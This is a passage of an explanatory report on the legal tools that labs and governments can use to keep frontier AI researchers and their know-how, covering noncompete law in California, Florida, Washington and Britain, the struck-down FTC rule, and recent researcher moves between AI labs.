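# Noncompetes, security clearances and other legal tools for retaining AI researchers

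## What leaves with a researcher, and what the law can restrict

Employers and governments have several legal tools for limiting where skilled staff work next and what they take with them. Some are terms in an employment contract. The best known is the noncompete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor or start a competing business for a set time after leaving. Others rest on statute or on the powers of the state, such as trade secret law, security clearances for access to classified information, and orders that stop someone at the border. These tools matter in AI because a handful of companies train the most capable models and compete for the few people who know how to do it. These companies are usually called frontier labs, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

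### What the employer loses

When a researcher resigns, her employer loses her labour, such as the experiments she would have run next month. It keeps the secrets she could write down, but it no longer has them to itself. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to AI companies by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists code, model architectures, training data, optimisation methods and deployment strategies. One could add the data mixture (the proportions in which a lab combines its sources of training data), the training recipe (the steps and settings that turn the data into a model) and the record of failed experiments, which would spare a rival from repeating them.

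Some of these secrets are easy to carry. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how hard it is to steal. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises, but the attention mechanism central to today's language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts RAND consulted judged that even the weakest class of adversary, roughly an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could obtain secrets through former employees. This is the judgment of twenty people, not a count of incidents, but there is little reason to doubt it, since the adversary only has to ask a former employee.

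A researcher also leaves with knowledge she could not write down even if she tried. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In an AI lab, this tacit knowledge includes judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* adds the ability to recruit other scientists.

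*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict how a training run will go, gives a rough measure of how much know-how is still unwritten. It distinguishes between being able to describe a component of training, implement it, and anticipate what it will do to a run. Current models are somewhere between the first level and the last. They do much worse on failed runs and on reward curves (the record of a model's score during reinforcement learning) than on ordinary loss curves, and practitioners also write up failures and reward curves least often. So a good part of what a departing researcher knows about failure probably exists only in her head and in her employer's logs.

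That boundary is moving. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* shows that a model can draw tacit knowledge out of an expert's recorded decisions and put it into words for novices. A lab that did this with its own staff would keep a copy of know-how it now loses when they leave. However, the people who left would still have that knowledge, and the written copy could be stolen.

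### Sorting the tools by what they restrict

Employers use noncompete clauses to limit a researcher's next job. California voids these clauses, but Google DeepMind has used them in Britain. Employers can also require a notice period, the time between resigning and the end of employment, during which the contract still binds. An employee on garden leave stays on full pay but may not work or join another employer. Employers enforce these limits by suing for damages or for an injunction, a court order to do or not do something, backed by penalties for contempt.

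Limits on disclosure leave the researcher free to take any job. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to disclose or use the employer's secret information. Even without a signed agreement, trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. State secrecy law does the same for classified information, and people who break it can go to prison.

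Limits on access take effect earlier than the other tools because they restrict what a researcher learns. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may access classified information. Private labs can also limit access by dividing their work into compartments, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle for protecting techniques. Limits on travel are the bluntest tool. An exit ban is a state order that stops a person from leaving the country, and no private employer can issue one.

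| What the tool restricts | Main tools | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next job | Noncompete clause, notice period, garden leave | The employer, through a civil court | Notice and garden leave: until employment ends. Noncompete: the period in the contract, if the court accepts it |
| Disclosure | Confidentiality agreement, trade secret law, secrecy law | The employer in a civil court; prosecutors where the disclosure is a crime | The term of the contract, or as long as the information stays secret |
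| Access | Security clearance, compartments inside a lab | The government that grants the clearance; the lab's own security staff | Until the government or lab withdraws access, or the job ends |
| Travel | Exit ban, duty to ask permission before a trip | Border officers and police | Until the state lifts the restriction |

The table omits two other devices because they do not restrict the researcher. The first is a no-poach agreement, in which employers agree not to recruit or hire each other's staff. The second is pay that employees forfeit if they leave, which makes leaving expensive, though a rival can cover the loss. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's offers during its July 2025 hiring drive included compensation for equity that recruits gave up at their old companies.

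### Three aims that people run together

"Retaining" a lab's researchers can mean keeping them at the lab, keeping them from working for a rival, or keeping what they know secret. A tool that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. Garden leave keeps a researcher from working for a rival, but the lab pays her full salary while she does no work. A confidentiality agreement restricts what she can disclose but lets her join a rival immediately. Withdrawing her clearance protects future secrets, but she can no longer work on the classified project. An exit ban keeps her in the country, where she may still join a rival lab.

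Employers often try to keep a researcher from joining a rival as an indirect way to protect secrets, because they can easily find out where she works but cannot hear what she tells her new team. A ban on taking the job also keeps her know-how from the rival, which disclosure rules mostly do not. Trade secret law, for example, does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that in AI, confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information, but tacit expertise and general methods still spread as researchers change jobs.

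A ban on a researcher's next job only delays the move, and the value of that delay depends on how fast the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a researcher who sits out a year returns to a field that needs roughly a third of the computing power for the same result, and part of what she knew is stale. But techniques can give an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years, and a one-year restriction does little to protect the longer-lasting ones.

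### Courts will not order anyone to work

None of the contract tools can make a researcher keep working for her employer. Courts in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, will sometimes stop a person from working elsewhere, but they will not order her to work.

The distinction goes back to *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). The singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform exclusively at Her Majesty's Theatre in London for three months, but Covent Garden offered her more money. The court forbade her to sing anywhere else. Lord St Leonards, who heard her appeal, admitted that he could not make her sing at Her Majesty's, though he plainly hoped the order would encourage her to do so.

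Modern law keeps the rule. In Britain, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* forbids courts to compel an employee to work or to go anywhere for work. Under California's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a court cannot order someone to fulfill an obligation to render personal service. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) Sections on Specific Performance*, goes further. It says a court should also refuse to bar someone from serving another employer if the probable result would be to force her back into an undesirable working relationship or to leave her without other reasonable means of making a living.

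American courts have taken that limit seriously. When the singer Anita Baker left a small record company for Warner in 1984, the company failed to get an injunction against her, then sought one forbidding Warner to employ her. Kingsley (1986), in *Beverly Glen Music, Inc. v. Warner Communications, Inc.*, refused that too, because the injunction's only purpose was to cut off her livelihood until she went back. The judge also wrote that compelling an unwilling employee to work would violate the US Constitution's Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude.

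California allows one exception. A court may restrain the breach of a written contract for services of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character" if money could not make good the loss and the pay meets a minimum. The statutory minimum, as FindLaw reproduces it, starts at $9,000 for the first year, which a frontier lab might pay a researcher in a day or two. AI researchers seem to fit these terms rather well, but they usually have not promised to stay. Most American employees work "at will", meaning they may quit at any time, for any reason, without breaking their contracts. Krawiec and Oman (2025) observe in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* that promises to work for a fixed term are rare outside a small elite of chief executives, athletes and entertainers.

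Even where an injunction is available, it works badly against people rich enough to stop working. Krawiec and Oman describe the case of the basketball player Rick Barry, who signed with Oakland for the 1967–68 season while still under contract to the San Francisco Warriors. A court barred him from playing for Oakland, but he sat out the season rather than return to the Warriors. The Warriors took in about $346,000 from ticket sales. The trial court thought they would have taken in about $750,000 with Barry, but it awarded them no damages for the difference. A researcher with a fortune in equity could also sit out an injunction.

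Krawiec and Oman think the rule against ordering employees to perform their contracts is a mistake. They note that the US Supreme Court has never decided whether the Thirteenth Amendment requires it, and that the military already has a strong right to hold people to their service. They would let courts order performance for up to a year if both sides had expressly agreed to that remedy and had roughly equal bargaining power, for instance because the employee had a lawyer. Telman (2025) supports a careful expansion along these lines but doubts that it would work in every situation they propose. A well-advised AI researcher on a fixed-term contract is quite similar to the employee they have in mind. The proposal is not law, and it would not help a lab whose staff work at will.

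### Movement between labs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are free to leave, and they often change employers. Anthropic retained 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, according to data from the venture capital firm SignalFire reported by Fortune (2025). Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

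DeepMind's position had worsened by the summer of 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from the British company Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering posts at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 ratios of hires to departures were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio even if many people leave, so the ratios are an imperfect measure of loyalty. Anthropic's research and engineering staff, for example, had been growing by about 152% a year. Where people went is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and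 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60% to three direct rivals.

The best-known moves of 2025 were to Meta. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), a best-effort list of publicly reported moves, lists twelve researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that year, including Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who left OpenAI's Zurich office together. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer architecture behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed him. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind.

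The gap between jobs can be very short. Cat Wu, who managed products and is not a researcher, left Anthropic on 30 October 2026. On 5 November, iFeng's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code前负责人Cat Wu宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed hiring her.

This kind of instability predates the current competition over pay. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed job moves between firms from 2010 to 2022 and looked at the 10% of firms most central to the network. In the United States, 72.6% of the central firms in AI hiring stayed in that top tenth from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work.

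### Why this bears on a joint project

Several states might one day own or run a frontier AI project together (a "joint project"), perhaps to develop the technology more slowly or under shared control. Such a project would need many of the same researchers, and some of them want to be first. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that status, ambition and ideological differences can matter to them as much as money, so a generous salary might not be enough to keep them. A researcher who thought the project too cautious could resign, take her know-how to a company or state outside it, and resume the race there. She could also start her own company. David Silver left DeepMind around the start of 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated mission is to create superintelligence. By April he had raised $1.1 billion. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders,"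 hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026) reported that by September he had hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. It is unclear how far the law could stop researchers from leaving a joint project to found a rival and then hiring their former colleagues. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what legal precedent exists for securing algorithmic secrets and how governments keep former spies from defecting.

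## Noncompete clauses in the United States: California's ban and the failed federal rule

Congress has never passed a general statute on noncompete clauses, so whether a lab can enforce one against a departing researcher depends mostly on which state's law applies. The clause is usually void in California, while a Florida judge may have to order the researcher to comply with it for as long as four years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, tried in 2024 to replace these state laws with a nearly complete national ban, but the attempt failed.

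### The test most states apply

Most states enforce a noncompete clause if a court finds it reasonable. *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the Northern District of Texas ruling that ended the federal rule, notes that Texas courts have enforced reasonable clauses since at least 1899. The clause must accompany an otherwise valid arrangement, such as a job or the sale of a business, and protect a legitimate interest of the employer, such as trade secrets or customer relationships. A wish for less competition does not qualify. The court also considers whether the clause's duration, the area it covers and the kinds of work it rules out go further than the employer's interest requires.

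If a lab in such a state wants to keep a researcher who knows its training recipe from joining a rival, it should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. A one-year limit is unremarkable, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Florida Doubles Down on Non-Competes as Florida CHOICE Act Becomes Law*, most states set no maximum length at all. The geographic limit is more awkward. A limit by town or sales territory makes sense for a doctor or a salesman, but a frontier lab has rivals on several continents and would want a worldwide ban. The kinds of work the clause bans would therefore probably matter most. A ban on all work in AI would likely fail because it would leave the researcher without a trade, but a ban on training large language models for a few named competitors has a better chance.

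States also differ on what each side must prove. Under Florida's long-standing general noncompete statute, according to an article in the National Law Review, the employer must show that the restraint is necessary, and the employee must then show that it is too broad or too long. If the employee succeeds, the judge must narrow the clause and enforce what is left, so employers have little reason to draft narrow clauses in the first place.

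Some legislatures have added their own conditions. Washington State's current law, which a ban will replace in June 2027, requires an employer to disclose a noncompete in writing by the time the employee accepts the job. If the employee signs it later, the employer must give her something extra in return. Courts must presume that a noncompete lasting more than eighteen months is unreasonable. An employer that lays someone off can enforce the clause only if it pays her base salary during the enforcement period, less what she earns elsewhere. The law also voids noncompetes for employees who earn less than a threshold, which was $126,858.83 in 2026 according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Frontier researchers earn far more than that, so pay thresholds don't protect them.

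### California's ban

California rejected the reasonableness test in 1872, as Fisher Phillips' *California Courts Weigh In On Non-Compete Agreements* (2010) recounts. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it keeps anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The section has few exceptions, and none for clauses that seem reasonable. Federal courts applying California law still came to allow a "narrow restraint", one that closed off only a small part of a person's market.

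California's Supreme Court rejected that exception for narrow restraints in 2008. Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 142 Cal. App. 4th 603 (2006)* (2006) summarises his agreement, which barred him for 18 months after leaving from working for any client whose account he had handled in his last 18 months at the firm. It also barred him from soliciting the firm's clients or staff. He could still do tax work for everyone else, which made his case a good test of the exception.

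When Andersen was breaking up after the Enron scandal, the bank HSBC bought part of its tax practice and offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from his noncompete only if he gave up his legal claims against the firm, and he refused. According to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)* (2008), Andersen then dismissed him and withheld his severance pay, and HSBC withdrew its offer.

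In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), Andersen argued before the Supreme Court of California that "restrained" in section 16600 should mean "prohibited". On that reading, an employer could reasonably limit where someone worked so long as it left her some way to practise her profession. The court rejected this argument, and the law firm Allen Matkins (2008) wrote that it had "decisively shut the legal door" on clauses outside the statutory exceptions. The court ruled against Edwards on part of his case, holding that a release of "any and all" claims was not unlawful merely because it failed to exclude claims that an employee cannot waive. But according to Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008), the court also decided that an employer who uses even an unenforceable noncompete may be liable for interfering with a former employee's prospects.

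A void clause can still keep people in their jobs if they do not know it is void. Fifteen years after *Edwards*, California's legislators found that employers there were still having staff sign plainly unenforceable clauses. They passed two laws in response, both in force since 1 January 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) makes any noncompete that is void under California law unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer may not enter into such a contract or try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it and worked entirely in another state. Doing either is a civil violation. An employee, former employee or job applicant can sue for damages, an injunction or both, and an employer that loses must pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees.

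The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023), or AB 1076, wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600, so that an employment noncompete is void "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless a statutory exception applies. AB 1076 also made it unlawful to put such a clause in an employment contract or to require an employee to sign one. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including former staff employed after 1 January 2022, that their clauses were void. They had to notify each person individually, by both post and email. Failing to send proper notices was an act of unfair competition, and Troutman Pepper (2024) warned that employers could face a civil penalty for each violation.

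Section 16600 now also covers contracts that the restrained person never signed, such as an agreement between two companies that limits where a third person can work. California labs can still use confidentiality agreements and trade secret lawsuits, which serve much of the same purpose as noncompetes in other states.

### Founders who sell their companies

California does enforce noncompetes against people who sell a business. Someone who sells a company's goodwill, or an owner who disposes of all her shares in it, may promise the buyer not to start or run a similar business in the area where the company has operated. The promise lasts only while the buyer runs a similar business there. Without this exception, a buyer could pay for a company's customers and reputation and then lose them to the seller.

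An AI company bought for its staff fits the exception poorly. Suppose a frontier lab buys all the shares of a San Francisco start-up, mainly to get its twenty researchers, and the founder, who owned 30%, promises not to compete for three years. The promise appears enforceable. But if the lab then drops the start-up's product and moves everyone onto its own models, the founder could argue that the buyer is no longer carrying on the business she sold. The lab would answer that it also builds AI models, and much would depend on how similar a court thought the two businesses were.

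The lab may also have bought no shares. In several recent AI deals, the buyer paid to license a start-up's technology and hired its leading people, while the company continued to operate. Google's 2024 deal with Character.ai, which brought Noam Shazeer back to Google, took this form. A founder who joins the lab under such a deal but keeps her shares has not disposed of her ownership. Unless the company sold its goodwill, her promise not to compete looks like an ordinary employee noncompete, which is void in California.

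The promise also has to protect the sale. In *Fillpoint v. Maas* (2012), a shareholder had sold his stock in a video game company and gone to work for the buyer. He had promised in the purchase agreement not to compete for three years after the sale, and in his employment agreement not to compete for a year after leaving. He left after three years, and a California appeals court refused to enforce the employment promise because it restrained him as an employee. A founder who sells her company to a lab and stays until the promise in her purchase agreement expires can therefore go straight to a rival.

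Early employees often own a little of the company too. California sets no minimum stake, and the law firm Proskauer notes that courts there have applied the exception to an owner of less than 3%. A bill to raise the minimum to 10% failed in 2023. But courts look for shams. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical company had a doctor buy 9% of its stock, which he had to sell back when he left, and the court held that this was a device for getting around section 16600. Washington's new law will set a minimum of 1%. Under that rule, a researcher with 0.5% of a start-up that sold for $2 billion would receive about $10 million and still be free to compete.

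### Escaping a noncompete by moving to San Francisco

Suppose a researcher in Texas signs a one-year noncompete that is valid there, then resigns and takes a job with a lab in San Francisco. FW Cook's *California's New Noncompete Statute Has Nationwide Implications* (2023) discusses a similar case involving an executive. A Texas judge applying Texas law would enforce the clause if it was reasonable, while a California judge applying California law would not. Her contract probably says that Texas law governs it and that any lawsuit must take place in Texas. Courts generally respect the choice of law. The main exception is when another state has a materially greater interest in the dispute and the chosen law would offend that state's fundamental policy.

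Microsoft and Google fought over a noncompete clause in 2005. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition researcher, had founded Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and was by then a vice-president at its headquarters in Washington State. That July he left to run Google's new research centre in China. His contract contained a one-year noncompete, and Microsoft sued him and Google in a Washington court. Within days Google sued in California, asking the court to declare the clause void.

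In September 2005 the Washington judge, Steven González, allowed Lee to work for Google and recruit staff for the China centre. But until the trial he could not work on search, speech or natural-language technology, the fields he knew from Microsoft. The federal judge hearing Google's California case put it on hold so that the earlier Washington suit could go first. The companies settled in December 2005, before the trial, so the courts never finally decided whether California law could free Lee from the noncompete. For about three months he could not do the technical part of his new job, which may be the part that matters to a lab worried about its secrets.

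SB 699 was meant to settle such conflicts in the employee's favour. In their findings, the legislators overstated the case law by declaring that California's courts "have been clear" that the state's policy overrides other states' laws when someone seeks work in California. An article on JD Supra points out that Californian courts had sometimes refused to invalidate a clause, either out of respect for another state's law or because the other state had the greater interest in the dispute. In *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a Californian judge should not have ordered an employer to stop pursuing its noncompete suit in Minnesota.

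Judges outside California do not have to follow its noncompete law. The leading example since SB 699 took effect is *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024). Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey. In February 2024 he joined a rival, Fanatics, in Los Angeles and sued in California to void his one-year noncompete. The contract specified Massachusetts law, and DraftKings sued there. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

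The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the order that September. The judges accepted that California has a strong policy against noncompetes but were not persuaded that its interest was materially greater than that of Massachusetts. They also refused Hermalyn's fallback request to exempt California from the order, because the exemption would have let him do the work in Los Angeles that he had promised not to do.

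So moving to San Francisco helps a researcher, but it does not always free her from a noncompete. Her chances are best if her contract does not name another state's courts, a California court takes up the dispute before any other judge has ruled, and her former employer is slow or reluctant to sue. If another state's court has already issued an injunction, she risks contempt by ignoring it, and her new lab may prefer to keep her off the disputed work until the noncompete year ends, as Google had to do with Lee.

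### What the federal rule would have done

A national ban would have removed most of these conflicts within the United States. The FTC began studying noncompetes in 2018 and proposed a rule in January 2023. HR Dive reports that the proposal received about 26,000 public comments, about 25,000 in favour. The commissioners adopted the final rule by three votes to two on 23 April 2024. Kirkland & Ellis' *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Non-Compete Agreements; Significant Enforceability Challenges Likely* (2024) records that the vote split by party. The Democrats argued that noncompetes hold down wages and discourage new businesses and innovation, while the Republicans argued that the FTC had no authority to make the rule.

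The rule covered any term of employment that prohibited a worker from taking another job or starting a business in the United States after she left, penalised her for doing so, or prevented her from doing so in practice. "Worker" included contractors, interns and volunteers. The rule barred employers from entering into new noncompetes, enforcing old ones or telling workers that they were bound by one. It did not apply to noncompetes agreed as part of a genuine sale of a business, or to claims that arose before its effective date.

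The rule made a partial exception for senior executives. Employers could have kept enforcing existing noncompetes with them but could not have made new ones. A senior executive was defined as someone who earned at least $151,164 a year and held a policy-making position. The rule would therefore have ended the existing noncompete of a researcher who earned several million dollars but made no company policy. A chief scientist with authority over company policy might have stayed bound.

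Because of the words "in the United States," the definition also would not have covered a clause that stopped a researcher in Seattle from joining a lab in London but let her work for anyone at home.

The FTC estimated that one in five American workers, or about 30 million people, were subject to a noncompete. It is much harder to measure how many of them a noncompete has stopped from changing jobs.

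### The legal case against it

Ryan LLC, a Dallas tax services firm, sued on the day the FTC adopted the rule. The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups joined the case. On 3 July 2024 Judge Ada Brown blocked the rule only for those parties, and on 20 August she struck it down.

The challengers started from the undisputed principle that a federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. They and the FTC disagreed about two parts of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. Section 5 directs the FTC to prevent "unfair methods of competition" and describes how it can do so case by case, through a hearing and an order to stop. Section 6(g) lets it make "rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the Act. The FTC had found that noncompetes were an unfair method of competition, which Section 5 directed it to prevent, and it argued that Section 6(g) let it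 do so by rule.

The challengers replied that Section 6(g) allows only housekeeping rules, which govern how the FTC runs its own business, and not new law for employers. Brown agreed. She observed that the rulemaking power is in the second half of the seventh item in a list of twelve, and that nearly all the other items concern investigations. She reasoned that Congress would not have put such a large power there. Section 6(g) also sets no penalty for breaking a rule, and Congress in that era usually included one when it intended an agency's rules to have the force of law.

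She also relied on the agency's history. For its first 48 years, the FTC said it had no power to make substantive rules. It first claimed that power in 1962, and it issued no substantive rules under Section 6(g) between 1978 and the noncompete rule.

A 1973 precedent supported the FTC. In *National Petroleum Refiners*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Section 6(g) allows the agency to make binding rules. Two years later, Congress passed a statute setting out how the FTC could make rules against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the other half of Section 5. The statute did not affect "any authority" the agency had to make rules on unfair methods of competition. The FTC argued that Congress had thereby accepted the 1973 decision, and did so again in 1980 when it amended the Act without changing this power.

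Brown answered that a clause preserving whatever authority exists does not create any. That is true, but it does not settle whether the FTC already had the authority. The appeal court had decided in 1973 that it did, although that court's decisions do not bind Brown, who sits in Texas. The FTC's position on this point was stronger than the scale of its defeat suggests.

The challengers also argued that the FTC had to justify the rule even if it had the power to make it. Federal law requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency has not reasonably considered the problem or explained its choice. The FTC relied on its long study of noncompetes and on research comparing states that enforce them more or less strictly. Brown thought that research was irrelevant because it compared degrees of enforcement, while the rule was a nearly total ban, and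 she wrote that no state had enacted a rule as broad. She also found that the FTC had not properly weighed narrower options, such as targeting only the most harmful clauses. The agency argued that case-by-case enforcement leaves workers afraid to challenge their clauses, and that employers have other ways to protect their secrets.

Her remark about the states is hard to accept without qualification. California has voided employee noncompetes at every level of pay for well over a century. The FTC's rule was broader in that it would have covered all fifty states, but someone looking for evidence of the effects of a near-total ban could have started with California.

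Brown did not need to rule on the challengers' other arguments after deciding these two points: that Congress could not hand so much lawmaking power to an agency, that the rule unlawfully cancelled existing contracts and that the FTC was too independent of the president.

The FTC asked the judge to at least limit her order to the parties in the case. She declined, because the statute directs a court to "set aside" an unlawful rule and does not provide for doing so for only some people. Santeusanio, Sokol and colleagues (2024) told their clients in *District Court in Texas Sets Aside FTC Non-Compete Rule* that the order blocked the rule nationwide and for all employers. The rule had been due to take effect fifteen days later, on 4 September.

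Two other federal judges had taken different views that summer. In *ATS Tree Services v. FTC*, decided on 23 July, Judge Kelley Hodge in Pennsylvania refused to block the rule and found that the FTC probably had the power to make it. On 15 August, in *Properties of the Villages v. FTC*, Judge Timothy Corrigan in Florida thought that the Act allowed substantive rules on competition, but he blocked this one for the company that had sued because a change of such economic importance needed clearer permission from Congress. Hodge's ruling could not save the rule once Brown had set it aside nationwide.

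### How the rule ended

The FTC appealed both the Texas and Florida rulings. While the appeals were pending, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and Republicans took control of the agency. On 5 September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop both appeals, with Rebecca Slaughter, the remaining Democrat, dissenting.

Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" but also wrote that noncompetes can be "pernicious" and that employers sometimes abuse them. He complained that the FTC had spent thousands of hours on a rule that helped nobody, while bringing only four noncompete cases in four years. He promised to pursue individual employers under the FTC's existing powers. The day before, the agency had moved to stop Gateway Pet Memorial Services from using most noncompetes. It had also asked the public where such clauses were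 common, and Ferguson said warning letters to companies would follow. This approach rests on firmer legal ground, but taking on employers one at a time will reach few of the 30 million workers.

The federal rule banning noncompetes never took effect, although many news reports in April 2024 announced that the United States had banned them, and people still repeat this. Clauses enforceable under state law before April 2024 remained enforceable afterwards. When Washington State passed its own ban in March 2026, the legislature still wrote in its findings that the federal rules "have not been fully implemented" and that workers should not have to wait years for the courts. The FTC had given up on the rule six months earlier. The findings were out of date probably because the bill's sponsors introduced it in early 2025, while the appeals were still pending, and nobody updated the text.

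### Florida and Washington since 2025

With no federal rule, noncompete law varies by state. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026) lists five states that have enacted bans: California, Minnesota, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Washington. Foley & Lardner's *Florida Bucks Trend, Enacts New Employer-Friendly Noncompete Statute* describes a general trend towards restricting noncompetes, with Florida moving in the opposite direction.

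Florida's new law passed by large majorities and took effect in July 2025 without the governor's signature. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-213* (2025), also called the CHOICE Act, applies to people, other than health care practitioners, whose salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant county. An employer can bar a covered worker from competing for up to four years after she leaves, within whatever area the contract defines, and need not pay her during that time unless the contract requires it. The employer must tell her in writing that she has the right to consult a lawyer and give her at least seven days to consider the agreement. She must also acknowledge in writing that she will receive confidential information or customer relationships.

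Alternatively, the employer can use a garden leave agreement with a notice period of up to four years. It must keep paying her salary and providing her insurance during that period, but not discretionary bonuses. She does not have to work after the first 90 days, but she cannot take another job without the employer's permission. The employer can shorten the period with 30 days' notice, but she cannot. If she has signed both kinds of agreement, the time she spends on leave without working is subtracted from the noncompete period.

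The Act reverses much of the reasonableness test. When an employer applies to enforce a qualifying noncompete, the judge must issue a preliminary injunction that stops the employee from working for anyone else. She can have it lifted if she proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that her new work is not similar to the old and will not draw on confidential information or customer relationships, that her new employer does not compete with the old one in the area covered, or that the old employer has not paid what it promised. The judge must also bar the new employer from using her services, unless it can prove a similar defence.

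All of this evidence has to come from nonconfidential information, which would be a serious obstacle in AI. A researcher moving to a quite different problem could not use her new lab's unpublished plans to prove it.

At the rate of progress that RAND cited, the computing power needed for a given result would fall to about one sixty-fourth of its starting level in four years. Almost every specific technique the researcher knew would be out of date, and she would have fallen behind the field.

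None of the leading labs has its headquarters in Florida, so the Act's direct effect on them is probably small for now. It applies to qualifying agreements with anyone who works mainly in Florida, whichever state's law the contract names, and to those of Florida-based employers that choose Florida law. If a researcher left a Florida company for San Francisco, a Florida judge would have to issue the injunction, but the company's attempt to get it would be a civil violation in California under SB 699, and neither statute provides a way to resolve the conflict.

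The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026), which the governor signed on 23 March 2026, will void all employee noncompetes from 30 June 2027, including those already signed. Employers will not be allowed to threaten anyone with a noncompete, and they must make reasonable efforts by 1 October 2027 to notify current and former staff whose clauses have not yet expired. Someone whose employer breaks the law can recover actual losses or $5,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees.

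The Washington law defines a noncompete broadly, to include any term that makes a person repay or forfeit compensation because she has gone to work elsewhere in a lawful business. An employer therefore could not avoid the ban by cancelling an employee's shares if she joined a rival. Confidentiality agreements remain lawful, as do promises not to recruit former colleagues, and promises not to solicit customers for up to 18 months.

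The older law applies until 30 June 2027 and will still govern lawsuits that begin before that date. A well-paid researcher who resigns from a company in Seattle in December 2026 can therefore still face a noncompete suit. Microsoft won its injunction against Kai-Fu Lee under Washington law in 2005, but his noncompete clause would be void if Microsoft brought the same suit there after June 2027.

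## Noncompetes and paid leave in Britain: Google DeepMind and the promised reform

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the law on noncompetes falls between California's and Florida's. An English judge presumes that a noncompete is void but will enforce it if the employer shows it is reasonable. The employer can also put a departing researcher on garden leave until her notice period ends. Former DeepMind staff have described restrictions lasting up to a year. In October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate on noncompetes but did not say what the law would contain.

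### When a judge will enforce a noncompete

English law treats a noncompete as a restraint of trade, which is void unless it reasonably protects a legitimate interest. The modern doctrine comes from *Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt* (1894). Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms manufacturer, had sold his business and promised the company that took it over not to make guns or ammunition anywhere in the world for 25 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, enforced the promise. Lord Macnaghten wrote that a restraint is void unless it is reasonable in the interests of both the parties and the public. A worldwide ban could pass this test because the customers for such weapons were a small number of governments scattered across the world.

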